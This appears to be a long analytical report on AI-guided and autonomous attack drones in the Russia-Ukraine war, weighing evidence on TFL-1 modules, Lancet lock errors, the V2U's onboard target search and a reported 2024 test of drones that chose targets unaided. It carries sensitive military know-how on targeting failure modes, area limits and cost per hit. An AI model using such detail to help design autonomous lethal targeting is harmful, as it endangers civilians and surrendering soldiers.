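In a fair test, the same crews would fly guided and unguided drones in random order against the same kinds of target under the same jamming. Testers would count every launch, including those where the drone lost its link before the pilot could lock onto a target, and publish the failures alongside the hits. About 80 launches of each kind would usually be enough to detect a rise in the hit rate from 20% to 40%. The drones would cost roughly $85,000 in total, but crews would have flown most of them anyway.

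Without such a test, the choice of missions can distort the result. Crews may save guided drones for difficult targets, which would make the module look worse than it is, or use them only when the target is in plain view, which would make it look better. Comparing this year's guided flights with last year's unguided ones would understate what guidance adds if jamming has got worse. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that the share of drones reaching their targets was constantly falling.

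How much a module can improve the hit rate also depends on what counts as a hit. If the drones in Jajcay's tally that reached the target without exploding count as hits, his team's rate without guidance was already 53%, which is too high to double.

His tally also gives a rough idea of how much guidance could achieve. If onboard guidance had saved all the sorties lost to jamming and interference (37%), and every charge on those drones had worked, the success rate would have risen from 43% to 80%. A module that takes over in the last 500 metres could not have saved a drone that went down before its pilot found the target, but it might have saved some attacks that failed behind terrain or through a pilot's mistake. For a crew like Jajcay's, 80% therefore looks close to the best case.

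A hit may not disable the target, because crews expect a guided drone to land only within what operators described to CSIS as a "reasonable impact radius".

### What pilots complained about

Bohdan, a drone pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that the AI targeting his unit had tried was "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with moving targets, such as a vehicle driving over uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartia Brigade, said that trees can confuse the software and that it can mistake a puddle with a metallic reflection for a vehicle. He found it most useful once a target was burning and clearly visible. In one operation in Kharkiv region, his team activated the AI only after the first hit on a concealed vehicle. Attacks like that would raise a module's hit rate without showing that it can hit harder targets.

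Neither man named a product, so their complaints may not concern TFL-1. But an engineer whom Velhan quotes called reliable performance "extremely difficult", especially when the software must recognise soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

The makers' claims about moving vehicles sound more favorable than this. The Fourth Law gives a top target speed of 80 km/h, and CSIS reports the same for VGI-9, one of the most widely used rival systems. Both accounts could be right, because following a fast car along an open road is easier than following a slow truck that bounces over ruts and disappears behind trees. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting works best on flat, open ground.

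The Kyiv Independent reported that last-mile targeting, another name for terminal guidance, had relied on "fairly simple machine vision software" for more than a year, and compared the process to the focus tracking on an ordinary digital camera. Simple software can still work, as NORDA's trial with the S.U.V. showed. But Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones, and her suspicion carries some weight because her own study reports some of the most favourable published success rates.

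### The tank strike

*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank, in which guidance may have decided the outcome. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," a pilot from Ukraine's 58th Brigade with the call sign Mex told Reuters.

Mex knew the conditions, so his opinion is more credible than a manufacturer's. But this was one successful attack, and he could not know whether a drone without terminal guidance would also have hit. The report gives no number for the brigade's failures. It adds that people in the industry think the software often still needs improvement.

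Reuters does not name the module. TFL-1 is a natural candidate, because the brigade's commander, Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, endorsed it in The Fourth Law's July 2025 announcement and said his pilots had been using it since March. But Mex said he placed his marker when the car was still 2 to 3 km away, and TFL-1 was then supposed to work over only 500 metres.

He also said that the guidance had a "memory bank" trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects, so it would adjust a roughly placed marker to fit the vehicle. This is useful when the target is a few pixels wide, but it also gives the software a small part in choosing the target. If two vehicles are close together, the software might choose the one the pilot did not mean.

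### What a hit costs

The average cost of a hit is the cost of one launch divided by the hit rate. Suppose a drone costs $500, about what Jajcay estimated for a sortie, and hits 20% of the time. Each hit then takes five drones on average and costs $2,500. The table compares this drone with one carrying a $70 module (the approximate price reported by the Kyiv Independent) and one carrying a $150 kit (Makarchuk's estimate for a simple AI targeting system).

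| Equipment and hit rate | Cost per launch | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| No module, 20% | $500 | $2,500 |
| $70 module, 80% (Azhnyuk's claim) | $570 | $713 |
| $70 module, 40% (the rate only doubles) | $570 | $1,425 |
| $70 module, 50% (Nemesis's first strikes) | $570 | $1,140 |
| No module, 43% (Jajcay's team) | $500 | $1,163 |
| $150 kit that makes no difference, 20% | $650 | $3,250 |

The $70 module adds 14% to the price of a drone, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than 14%. For a crew that hit 20% of the time, the break-even rate is 22.8%. A buyer could therefore think the module worth trying without believing the 80% claim, or even that the rate would double. For a crew that already hit 43% of the time, a guided rate of 50% would save only about $23 a hit. This may be why experienced pilots could find the technology disappointing while their commanders kept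 ordering it.

CSIS reports a larger saving, with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. At $500 per drone, eight or nine cost $4,000 to $4,500, while one or two fitted with the $70 module cost $570 to $1,140.

These calculations leave out the crew's time and the danger of staying in position for another launch, both of which strengthen the case for guidance. They also leave out the harm from hitting the wrong thing. A dive into a puddle counts the same as any other miss, and a hit on the wrong truck could even count as a success.

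The last row of the table helps explain an early setback. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian guidance company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024. Then a company began selling cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. Units configured them poorly, the guidance did not work, and by June interest had collapsed. Pilots often preferred to buy another drone rather than an expensive attachment, which was sensible if the attachment did not raise the hit rate.

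Factory installation removed much of this problem. From September 2025, Vyriy fitted TFL-1 as standard to one of the most widely used FPVs at the front, so crews no longer had to configure the module or choose between it and a spare drone. Official approval allowed guided models to be bought through the state's purchasing platforms. A guided night version with a thermal camera cost 48,000 hryvnias in July 2026, a little over $1,000. On a drone at that price, a $70 module needs to raise the hit rate by only about 7% to pay for itself.

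The government also rewarded units for using guidance. Ukrainian units earn "e-points" for confirmed strikes and exchange them for equipment, and Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reports an extra point for each confirmed kill with a guided drone. This gives crews a reason to use the module even when they could fly the attack by hand, and perhaps to credit it with hits in which the software played little part. Velhan counted around 20 brigades using TFL-1 in November 2025. A year later the company claimed more than 70 military units, though some of those may be smaller than a brigade.

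## Russia's Lancet and V2U: wrong locks and onboard search

A guided drone's lock can move from the chosen target to another object, so the drone can hit the wrong thing even when it flies without a fault. In footage published in late January 2024, a Russian Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

The Lancet is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that can circle before it dives into its target and explodes. ZALA Aero, a company linked to the Kalashnikov arms group, makes it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* puts the usual price estimate at around $50,000, about a hundred times the cost of an ordinary FPV drone. According to the Kyiv Independent, crews normally launch the Lancet from a catapult after longer-range reconnaissance drones have found a target.

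### The automatic lock of late 2023

Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes an early video of the target lock, from an attack on 18 October 2023. The target, apparently a rocket launcher, was about 9 km from the front near Toretsk. The operator kept it inside a large square frame until a green border closed around it and the words "target acquired" appeared. The cross-hairs then stayed on it until the strike. Russian Telegram channels attributed the lock to a new model, but the aircraft looked like an ordinary Lancet, so ZALA had probably just updated the software. Defence Blog concluded that the drone still relied on its operator.

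The debris-pile footage followed three months later. On 14 February 2024 the journalist David Hambling wrote that about two weeks of new Lancet videos had shown neither the "target locked" message nor the box around the target. He inferred that the maker had released the software too early and withdrawn it. According to Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*, three drone experts thought he was probably right, though one of them, Alexander Kott, doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

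Two weeks of videos is weak evidence, since Russia chooses which ones to publish and could have hidden the message. The box also never showed whether the software was guiding the drone or only highlighting the target for an operator who was still steering.

If ZALA did withdraw the feature, a similar one appeared later. SOFX's *Advancements in Autonomous Warfare Show Russian Kamikaze Drone Targeting with AI* describes later footage in which the lock message names the vehicle type instead of being generic. A Lancet operator said in an interview that for the final approach he could switch on an aid called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". CSIS traces the name to IRRA, software that ZALA's civilian drones use to spot fires and faults at energy sites.

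ZALA has also credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like human steering than autonomous guidance. In spring 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service, the HUR, said pilots still had to steer the Lancet in real time while Russia tried to add autonomous guidance, according to Euromaidan Press' *GUR*.

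That statement followed the discovery of Lancet debris in central Kyiv on 16 March 2026. The retired major Oleksii Hetman went further in TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*, saying that such drones carry a stored picture of the target and search for it without outside signals. This was his opinion of how they worked, not a finding from an examination. The HUR said only that the debris might indicate a modernised Lancet, according to UNN's *The GUR confirmed Lancet debris during a Russian attack*.

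### Why a lock can jump

Nobody has published the cause of the January error, but one of several possibilities is that the lock drifted gradually off the target. Tracking software keeps refreshing its picture of the target during the dive. If smoke or a branch covers part of a vehicle, the refreshed picture may include some of the ground beside it. The next search is then slightly more likely to match the ground, and after several rounds the lock can end up on something else.

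Software that recognises categories can make a similar error for a different reason. It scores each object by how closely it resembles a target such as a tank. Merlin Hipp, the founder of a German company that trains such software, showed a Euromaidan Press reporter scores of up to 90% for nearby Russian vehicles and lower scores for those farther away (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). An armoured vehicle under netting might score only slightly higher than a heap of scrap beside it, and a change of viewing angle could make the scrap score higher. A Ukrainian drone programmer told the same outlet that reliability falls quickly when the target is only a few pixels across.

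The operator needs a working link to correct a jump, and may not have time even with one. At the Lancet's stated top speed of about 300 km/h, the last 100 metres take 1.2 seconds. If the January footage came from the Lancet's own camera, the operator was still receiving video when the drone swerved, and may have seen the error without being able to react.

Once the link is lost, the drone will attack whatever its software is tracking unless the software drops the lock. The Lancet hit debris, but the same error beside a house could send a drone into the house. Published videos probably underrepresent these errors, because a drone that has lost its link sends back no video of where it went.

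### What investigators found in the V2U

The V2U is a small propeller-driven attack drone with a 2.9 kg warhead. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it can find its own targets. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025, in the Sumy region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated in mid-May that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day. That would be 900 to 1,500 a month, at least twice the roughly 400 Lancets that CSIS reports for September 2025.

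The often-quoted V2U range of 100 km is for a petrol-engined version. For the electric version, Beskrestnov has given both 40–60 km and 80 km. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* gives a cruising speed of 60 km/h and a flight time of up to an hour, which fits the lower estimate.

The HUR published its findings on 9 June 2025. The table sets them and later discoveries beside the conclusions that investigators and analysts drew.

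| Found or seen | Inferred | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A good camera, a large storage drive and a laser rangefinder pointing down | The drone navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures | The rangefinder may only measure height |
| A single satellite-navigation receiver | Russia expected jamming and relied mainly on other navigation | The drone could still use satellites where nobody jams them |
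| A computer able to run recognition software | The drone searches for targets and selects them | The same computer could highlight targets for a pilot |
| A mobile-network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card | An operator could fly the drone by video | Whether anyone did so in a particular attack |
| No modem in at least three later drones | The drone had become fully autonomous | It could fly to a stored location without choosing among targets |
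| Different colours on the wings | Drones recognise one another and fly as a group | CSIS says nobody can confirm this |

The HUR was more careful about navigation than about targeting. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that the drone "presumably" used stored photographs of the terrain. But the statement quoted by Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, calls the ability to search for and select targets the drone's "key feature", without qualification. A capable computer makes this possible but doesn't prove that the drone could do it. Recovered software is better evidence, and CSIS later cited it in reporting that the drone ran a trained recognition network.

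### The market at Velykyi Burluk

In the case analysts cite most often, Beskrestnov reported on 24 May 2025 that seven V2Us had formed a circle above Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, and then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. He said the drones had apparently detected the cluster and selected it as a target.

CSIS's 2026 account lists this among "documented combat incidents" and says the drones left a preplanned mission, but does not explain how anyone knew what that mission was. V2Us recovered that summer still carried modems, so an operator could have chosen the market or redirected the drones to it.

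If the software did choose its targets, Long War Journal suggests that it may have been unable to tell some civilian targets from military ones, or that its developers may have trained it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because soldiers on both sides often drive them. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that a drone would struggle to identify a civilian car used by an army unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in.

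### Drones with no modem

Later wrecks are stronger evidence that nobody could intervene. In September 2025 Beskrestnov said investigators had found at least three V2Us with no modem. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reports him saying that the drone now had no communication channel and could fly alone along a road or railway looking for a target. CSIS also reports drones without modems from October and November.

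Nobody could have approved a target or aborted an attack after launching a V2U without a modem. That doesn't show that the software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to stored coordinates and dive. A hit by one of these drones on a vehicle that had arrived after the launch would be stronger evidence. Beskrestnov said a drone had already attacked a crowd in a market, but he appears to mean the May incident, when V2Us had modems.

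CSIS read the missing modems as "a clear transition toward fully autonomous operation". But in early 2026, Beskrestnov showed a V2U with a mesh modem that would let an operator control it in real time. Russia may use the V2U both with and without a modem, or may have removed the modem only until it had a better one. The evidence makes onboard search likely for at least some V2Us, but showing whether the drone or an operator chose the target in a particular attack requires evidence from that attack.

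The Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026) explain in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* that without satellite internet or a chain of relays, a distant drone can attack only places whose coordinates the crew already knows. Onboard search lets it attack moving vehicles too. Targeting errors would endanger people near the wrong targets, but the two organizations say even a 25% error rate would matter little to Russia if it launched enough drones.

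### The Tyuvik and the turn to optical fibre

Russia was also developing drones that left the choice of target to a person. The developers of one, the Tyuvik light attack drone, first presented it in June 2024 and announced serial production in mid-May 2025. According to ISW, the operator chooses the target and the drone can then complete the strike without satellite navigation or contact with a pilot. Russian experts said the autopilot used stored maps and image recognition. These are Russian claims, and ISW gives no combat results.

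In June 2025 ISW judged that neither army had yet used AI-equipped drones at scale. Both had problems with onboard target recognition and locks during 2024 and early 2025, and had concentrated on fibre-optic drones instead. ISW cited the Lancet's errors and said Russian developers had "likely" turned to cable to avoid waiting for the software to mature.

Ukrainian drone makers gave more direct evidence. The head of one company said in 2024 that weak guidance algorithms had held developers back. Another maker, after almost two years of testing, said in May 2025 that terminal guidance worked only "mediocrely" on small front-line drones. Their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres, and crews struggled to get a quadcopter close enough for the software to help. He found that the guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

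Optical fibre had advantages of its own, including easy mass production, so its success does not have to mean that recognition had failed completely.

### What 2026 has overtaken

ISW's judgment about scale is out of date. Ukrainian units have received tens of thousands of Underdog modules and, reportedly, tens of thousands of Bumblebees. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, now has basic terminal guidance as standard. Russia launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025.

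Much of this growth came from simple locks, though, which spread fastest in Russia and relied least on recognition software. The standard Molniya follows a moving object that an operator has marked, but does not recognise what the object is.

ISW also wrote that drones with these functions still needed a person to identify the target. Its Russia researcher Kateryna Stepanenko repeated in spring 2026 that automatic decision-making was "still missing". Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that by August, Ukrainian investigators who had examined wreckage from several attacks believed they could prove that Russian software had chosen the final target, including in July's fatal attack by an autonomous Molniya. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, says that attack may have been Russia's first of its kind, so he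 evidently considers the V2U's record unsettled.

ISW had expected Ukraine's large, connected stores of combat data to give it an advantage in training its software. In September 2026 Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelensky, said that Russia had moved ahead with the V2U and a new Molniya while Ukraine was not yet using such technology on a mass scale. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT, reported his remarks with approval. RT had an obvious interest in repeating them. Beskrestnov had no reason to flatter Russia, but he may have wanted to push Ukrainian developers to work faster.

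The finding about fibre has held up better. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Ukrainian soldiers had seen Molniyas trailing cable by late September 2025. A year later, most of the Ukrainian National Guard's drones used fibre. Recognition also remained uneven. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that software trained on footage of Russian tanks in fields still missed many tanks that people could see. Snow or a new coat of paint on the target can confuse it.

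### Which limits Russia sets

The Lancet is limited mainly by its reliance on an operator and a target chosen in advance. CSIS describes a ground station that selects the target from reconnaissance video and sends its coordinates and image to the drone. The Tyuvik is also limited by its operator's choice of target, which a stored map helps it reach.

Reporting on the V2U mentions no search area, lock timeout or list of permitted targets. Its stored terrain pictures would limit where it can navigate accurately, but nobody has reported that it must stay inside the mapped ground or break off at the edge. Battery life limits its range. With a range of 60 km, it could in principle come down anywhere in a circle of about 11,000 square kilometres around its launch point, and the petrol version could cover nearly three times that area. A crew may well program a narrower route within that circle.

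Evidence about target classes is scarce and mostly second-hand. CSIS says the V2U's software can pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. These classes are far too broad to protect civilians. Beskrestnov has said that Russian systems can recognise a soldier by a weapon. A Russian commander with the call sign Balu claimed in RT's *Командир Балу* (2026) that AI drones near Lyman picked out Ukrainian uniforms. If these claims are true, both classes are narrower than "person". But a weapon does not show which side its owner is on, and software that looks for uniforms could still pick out wounded or surrendering soldiers.

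Reporting shows no Russian rule that requires a person to approve a drone's target. In February 2025 a deputy prime minister said Russia would introduce no general law on AI for at least two years. A draft policy that August listed respect for human autonomy and a ban on harming people among its principles, but the government had not published the full text. A draft AI law from March 2026 explicitly exempts defence and security uses, according to CSIS, and would take effect only in September 2027 if adopted.

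Military plans are harder to check because, as CSIS notes, the state armaments programme is classified. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that in December 2025 Russia completed an armaments programme for 2027–2036 that includes AI in unmanned systems and some other weapons. A secret order on human approval could also exist. If a V2U has no modem, a person could comply with such an order only before launch, by approving a place or a kind of target rather than the specific object the drone hits.

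## The reported 2024 test near Chasiv Yar: an area as the main limit

As early as 2024, Ukraine may have tested drones whose operators approved an area instead of a target. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told the British magazine New Scientist that ten drones had flown to the front near Chasiv Yar and Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed Russian soldiers whom no person had selected. If confirmed, the attack would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

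### What Kokhanovskyy described

Kokhanovskyy was a professional gamer and games entrepreneur before he moved into drones, and now co-owns a company called Aero Center. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports him as saying that the test used quadcopters programmed to fly 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes. The quadcopters then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets in a set area and attacked what it found. They had no link in this mode, so nobody could watch their video or call them back. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones later checked the area, and he gave the results as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

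Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert and flight instructor, described the mode differently from Kokhanovskyy, in whose version the drones began to search once they had flown a planned distance. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, Svitan says that "Terminator" is software that starts when a drone loses its link, well past the point where it could still return to its own side. If so, Russian jamming could determine where the search begins, and the crew would have less control over which ground the drones searched. Kokhanovskyy's version is the better guide to the test itself because Svitan was commenting as an outsider.

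### One man's account

All the coverage of the test relies on Kokhanovskyy, who was not there. Glavnoe.in.ua reports that he said a Ukrainian military unit ran the test, so he presumably heard the results from someone else. According to Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about it.

The date of the test is also uncertain. Kokhanovskyy said it took place about two years before the interview, which would be mid-2024, but Glavnoe.in.ua and Komersant Ukrainian both place it during Ukrainian counteroffensive operations. Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. He may have meant a smaller counter-attack in 2024, or he may have been wrong by a year.

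Three later accounts make the story more definite, but none adds a second witness. In dev.ua's article, the couple of soldiers became "several". Niles writes that Kokhanovskyy's company sent the piloted drones, although a military unit had run the test. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm that "slammed into a field" and killed at least two combatants. "Swarm" usually implies that drones coordinate with one another, but none of Kokhanovskyy's quoted remarks show that these did.

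There are still reasons to take him seriously. He was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, where it would have been awkward to invent a story that contradicted the official position that people make the final decision. But he also makes drones and wants looser rules on autonomy, so a story about successful autonomous drones is useful to him. CNAS, a Washington think tank, judged in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* in February 2024 that the technology for such a weapon certainly existed. CSIS found a year later that Ukrainian systems "typically" did not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves, which does not rule out a single trial.

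A test of roughly this kind therefore probably took place, but it is much less certain that the drones killed the soldiers. Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar saw some of the heaviest fighting of the war, and a piloted drone that arrived later could have found men whom artillery had already killed. To rule this out, somebody would have had to look at the same ground shortly before the attack, and Kokhanovskyy is not reported to have mentioned such a check.

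Even if a separate drone hit each soldier and the truck, about seven of the ten drones are unaccounted for. They may have missed, crashed, found nothing or struck a target that another drone had already hit. They may also have hit something that the operators of the piloted drones did not notice or that nobody wanted to report.

Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. The piloted drones must have sent back pictures. If the unit released those pictures with earlier images of the area, the reported deaths would be more credible, but the pictures could not show what the software had recognised before each dive.

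### The Saker Scout claims of 2023

The Ukrainian company Saker had made a similar claim almost three years earlier about its Saker Scout, the reconnaissance drone that can identify 64 types of military object. On 17 October 2023, David Hambling reported in Forbes that the developers had confirmed Scouts were also attacking Russian forces autonomously. Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones* summarises the report and adds that the drones could keep working under jamming. They carried three kilograms of explosive up to 12 km. Saker officials described the autonomous attacks as small-scale, and CNAS noted in February 2024 that nobody had independently verified them.

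New Scientist called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot", according to The Decoder. In 2026, the magazine reported that autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. The two claims are compatible because the Scout reportedly attacked only objects such as tanks, not people, and there were no confirmed casualties. Both claims rely on statements from people in the drone business.

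Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* accepts that the Scout's attacks were almost certainly killing soldiers without a direct human command, but calls the claim "somewhat spurious" because a shell or mortar bomb has a similar effect. The comparison is fair for the explosion, but a gun crew chooses where a shell will land, while a Scout in autonomous mode would itself choose which vehicle to hit.

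Saker knew its product first-hand but was also selling it. Kokhanovskyy had no first-hand knowledge of the test, but his account has more checkable detail, including a place, a number of drones and a result. The two accounts also differ on what restrained the drones. The Scout was restrained by a list of target classes made up of military equipment, which protects most civilians wherever the drone flies. The drones near Chasiv Yar attacked people as well as equipment. Their software must have distinguished targets from objects such as trees, but "everything it sees" does not suggest a narrow list, which leaves the area as the main limit.

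### Drawing the boundary

A person sets an area limit before launch by marking an area on a map and loading its boundary into the drone. The drone compares its estimated position with the boundary and may attack only inside it. dev.ua describes the area in the 2024 test as a given radius, which suggests a circle. No account gives its size, which determines how much ground somebody has to check for civilians. A circle with a radius of 500 metres covers about 0.8 square kilometres, and doubling the radius quadruples that area.

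A village 2 km outside the search area is safe as long as the drone stays within the limit. No such protection is known for the V2U, for which no search area has been reported. A pixel lock does not provide it either, because a drone locked onto a truck will follow it into the village. An area limit would make the drone stop following the truck at the edge, provided the limit still applies once a dive has begun. Kokhanovskyy's published remarks do not cover whether it does, or what the drones would do if they found nothing.

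The area limit does not rule out any target inside the boundary. Smith writes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the operator now approves an attack on anything the software identifies inside "this box", instead of judging whether to attack a particular soldier or truck. That approval is sound only if three assumptions about the box hold, and the crew cannot correct any of them after launch.

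### Whether the drone knows where it is

The first assumption is that the drone can locate itself accurately. If the approved area is a square 1 km across and the drone's position estimate is off by 200 metres toward one side, a fifth of the ground it searches lies outside the square. Nobody has reported how the drones in the 2024 test navigated, though some later Ukrainian drones match the ground below to stored images.

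A careful crew could leave a margin by loading a smaller square than the one it had checked. A margin of 200 metres on every side would keep the drone inside the checked ground despite the error, but the square would then be only 600 metres across, with 36% of the original area. A crew that trusted its navigation might not accept so large a reduction.

A navigation error near Chasiv Yar may have endangered Ukrainian soldiers most. Glavnoe.in.ua describes the destination as a section of the front line itself, where the two armies' positions can be close together. By Bondar's account, the drone's software could not tell the two armies' soldiers apart, so it would not have prevented an attack on Ukrainian soldiers if the drone had strayed across the line.

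### Who is inside the area

The second assumption is that everyone in the area is a lawful target. Smith argues that geography matters because a commander can more easily assume that anyone who moves is hostile on an empty stretch of front, so the software does not have to distinguish a soldier from a medic or an army truck from a civilian one. In a city, the software would have to make these distinctions, which is the hardest technical problem in the field.

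Some residents often stay in front-line towns, and a person seen from above on a ruined street may be one of them. None of the accounts describes a search for civilians before the 2024 test. In *The Kill Zone*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute podcast, Lee and Putiata (2026) discuss how the belt of ground that drones make deadly has grown from a couple of kilometres deep to 15, 20 or more. A deeper belt makes more ground look suitable for this kind of attack, but it also takes in more villages and more of the roads people use to leave them, which weakens the assumption that everyone there is hostile.

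Even a fully evacuated area can contain people whom a soldier may not attack. A Russian soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is protected because of his conduct or condition, not his location, so limiting strikes to an area does not protect him. Someone can surrender to a piloted drone because its crew is watching and can turn it away. The crews in the 2024 test had no video, so they could not have seen a soldier put down his rifle and raise his hands.

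### Whether the area stays the same

The third assumption is that the area will not change between the crew's last look at it and the drone's attack. The drones near Chasiv Yar flew for about ten minutes before they started to search, and the search took more time. By comparison, a drone with The Fourth Law's module dives for about 36 seconds from its longest lock range.

In ten minutes a person can walk more than 800 metres, enough to cross most of a square kilometre, and a car at 40 km/h can travel nearly 7 km. To be confident that no civilian car would enter the area before the attack, a commander would need to know about or have closed every road within about 7 km. This might be realistic on roadless ground between two armies, but it would be much harder around a supply route, where drones have the most vehicles to hit.

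Another drone could watch the area, as one did at Borysivka, but the crew could not stop the attack if a family drove in. A shorter flight would help more, as would a short limit on how long the drone could search after arriving.

### Why the test was not repeated

Kokhanovskyy said the drones were never used more widely, and dev.ua reports that he blamed existing restrictions. Defence industry sources told New Scientist that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack on people. The rule is a plausible reason to stop, but it doesn't explain how the test went ahead. The unit may have acted before the rule existed, had an exception, or ignored it.

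The results may have mattered too. Tom's Hardware reports that one of the academics New Scientist consulted concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people involved is more effective militarily. There is little evidence for this inference, since an army can drop an effective weapon for legal or political reasons. Still, two soldiers and a truck from ten drones is not an obvious success. That is a success rate of 30% at best, below the 43% that Jajcay's team achieved with pilots.

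### The argument over changing the rules

Kokhanovskyy thinks Ukraine should loosen its restrictions, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that need a person only for the last step, so he would probably benefit from looser rules. He told New Scientist that better AI had started a discussion about how much autonomy weapons should have. Other officials at the press event said the government was already talking to defence companies about relaxing the rules.

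Ukrainian experts gave Komersant Ukrainian fuller reasons. Svitan said that at long range the radio horizon or jamming often keeps the operator from seeing the target. The aviation expert Konstantin Kryvolap would not give software such authority in peacetime, but thought war justified it when jamming kept an operator from working. Yevgeny Ievlev, a Ukrainian serviceman, said drones had greatly reduced Russia's advantage in numbers. Smith adds that Russia jams heavily and has shown less concern for civilian life, which pushes Ukraine to keep pace. He also thinks Ukraine has its own reason for restraint, because it is fighting mostly on its own land and its drones' mistakes would largely kill Ukrainians.

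Jamming is a weaker reason to give the software an area to search than these experts suggest. A drone with a pixel lock can also finish an attack without a link if the pilot sees the target first. An area is necessary only where the pilot can't get a picture, and at 3 to 5 km a fibre-optic drone can now provide one. The argument is stronger for distant targets and for an army short of pilots, since one crew could launch ten drones that search for themselves but can't fly ten by hand.

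Some objections would apply even if the software never made a mistake. Another academic told New Scientist that the test was horrendous and robbed its victims of human dignity. On this view, it is wrong to let a machine decide that a person should die, however small the area or accurate the recognition. Supporters can reply that being killed by an unseen artillery crew is not very dignified either. That weakens the objection but does not refute it, because with artillery a human crew decides to fire.

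McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting completely. An area limit is easy to relax under such incentives, because a commander can enlarge the circle a little for each mission without changing the drone or asking for a new kind of permission.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz is more concerned with who answers for a mistake. He argues that once a drone is jammed, people can be liable only for what they did before launch, and nobody can establish afterwards what the drone saw. He expects that a commander would probably escape prosecution if the drone killed someone unforeseeably while nobody was watching. That is a serious gap, but part of the decision can be recorded. If armies had to keep a record of the boundary, when it was drawn and the reconnaissance pictures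 used to draw it, an investigator could at least ask whether the commander had good reason to think the area was empty of civilians. Nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account suggests that anyone kept such a record in 2024.

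## Ukraine's mid-range strike drones in 2026: a target grid and recognised vehicles

In 2026 Ukraine began using large numbers of mid-range drones carrying software trained to recognise particular kinds of equipment. They fly to a chosen area first, as the drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly did. Ukraine calls attacks with these drones middle strikes. Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine says middle-strike drone operations are increasing pressure on Russian military infrastructure* gives their range as about 30 to 200 km, between the ranges of FPV drones and the weapons that hit sites deep inside Russia. Their targets include supply routes, ammunition depots, command posts, radars and air defence systems.

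In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of the National Guard's Azov Corps says his corps began testing modified fixed-wing drones in early winter and used them in combat from about January or February 2026. One of them is the Hornet, from the maker of Bumblebee. The basic model reaches 50 km, and the modified drones reach up to 250 km. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, puts the cost of such drones in the thousands of dollars and reports 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026.

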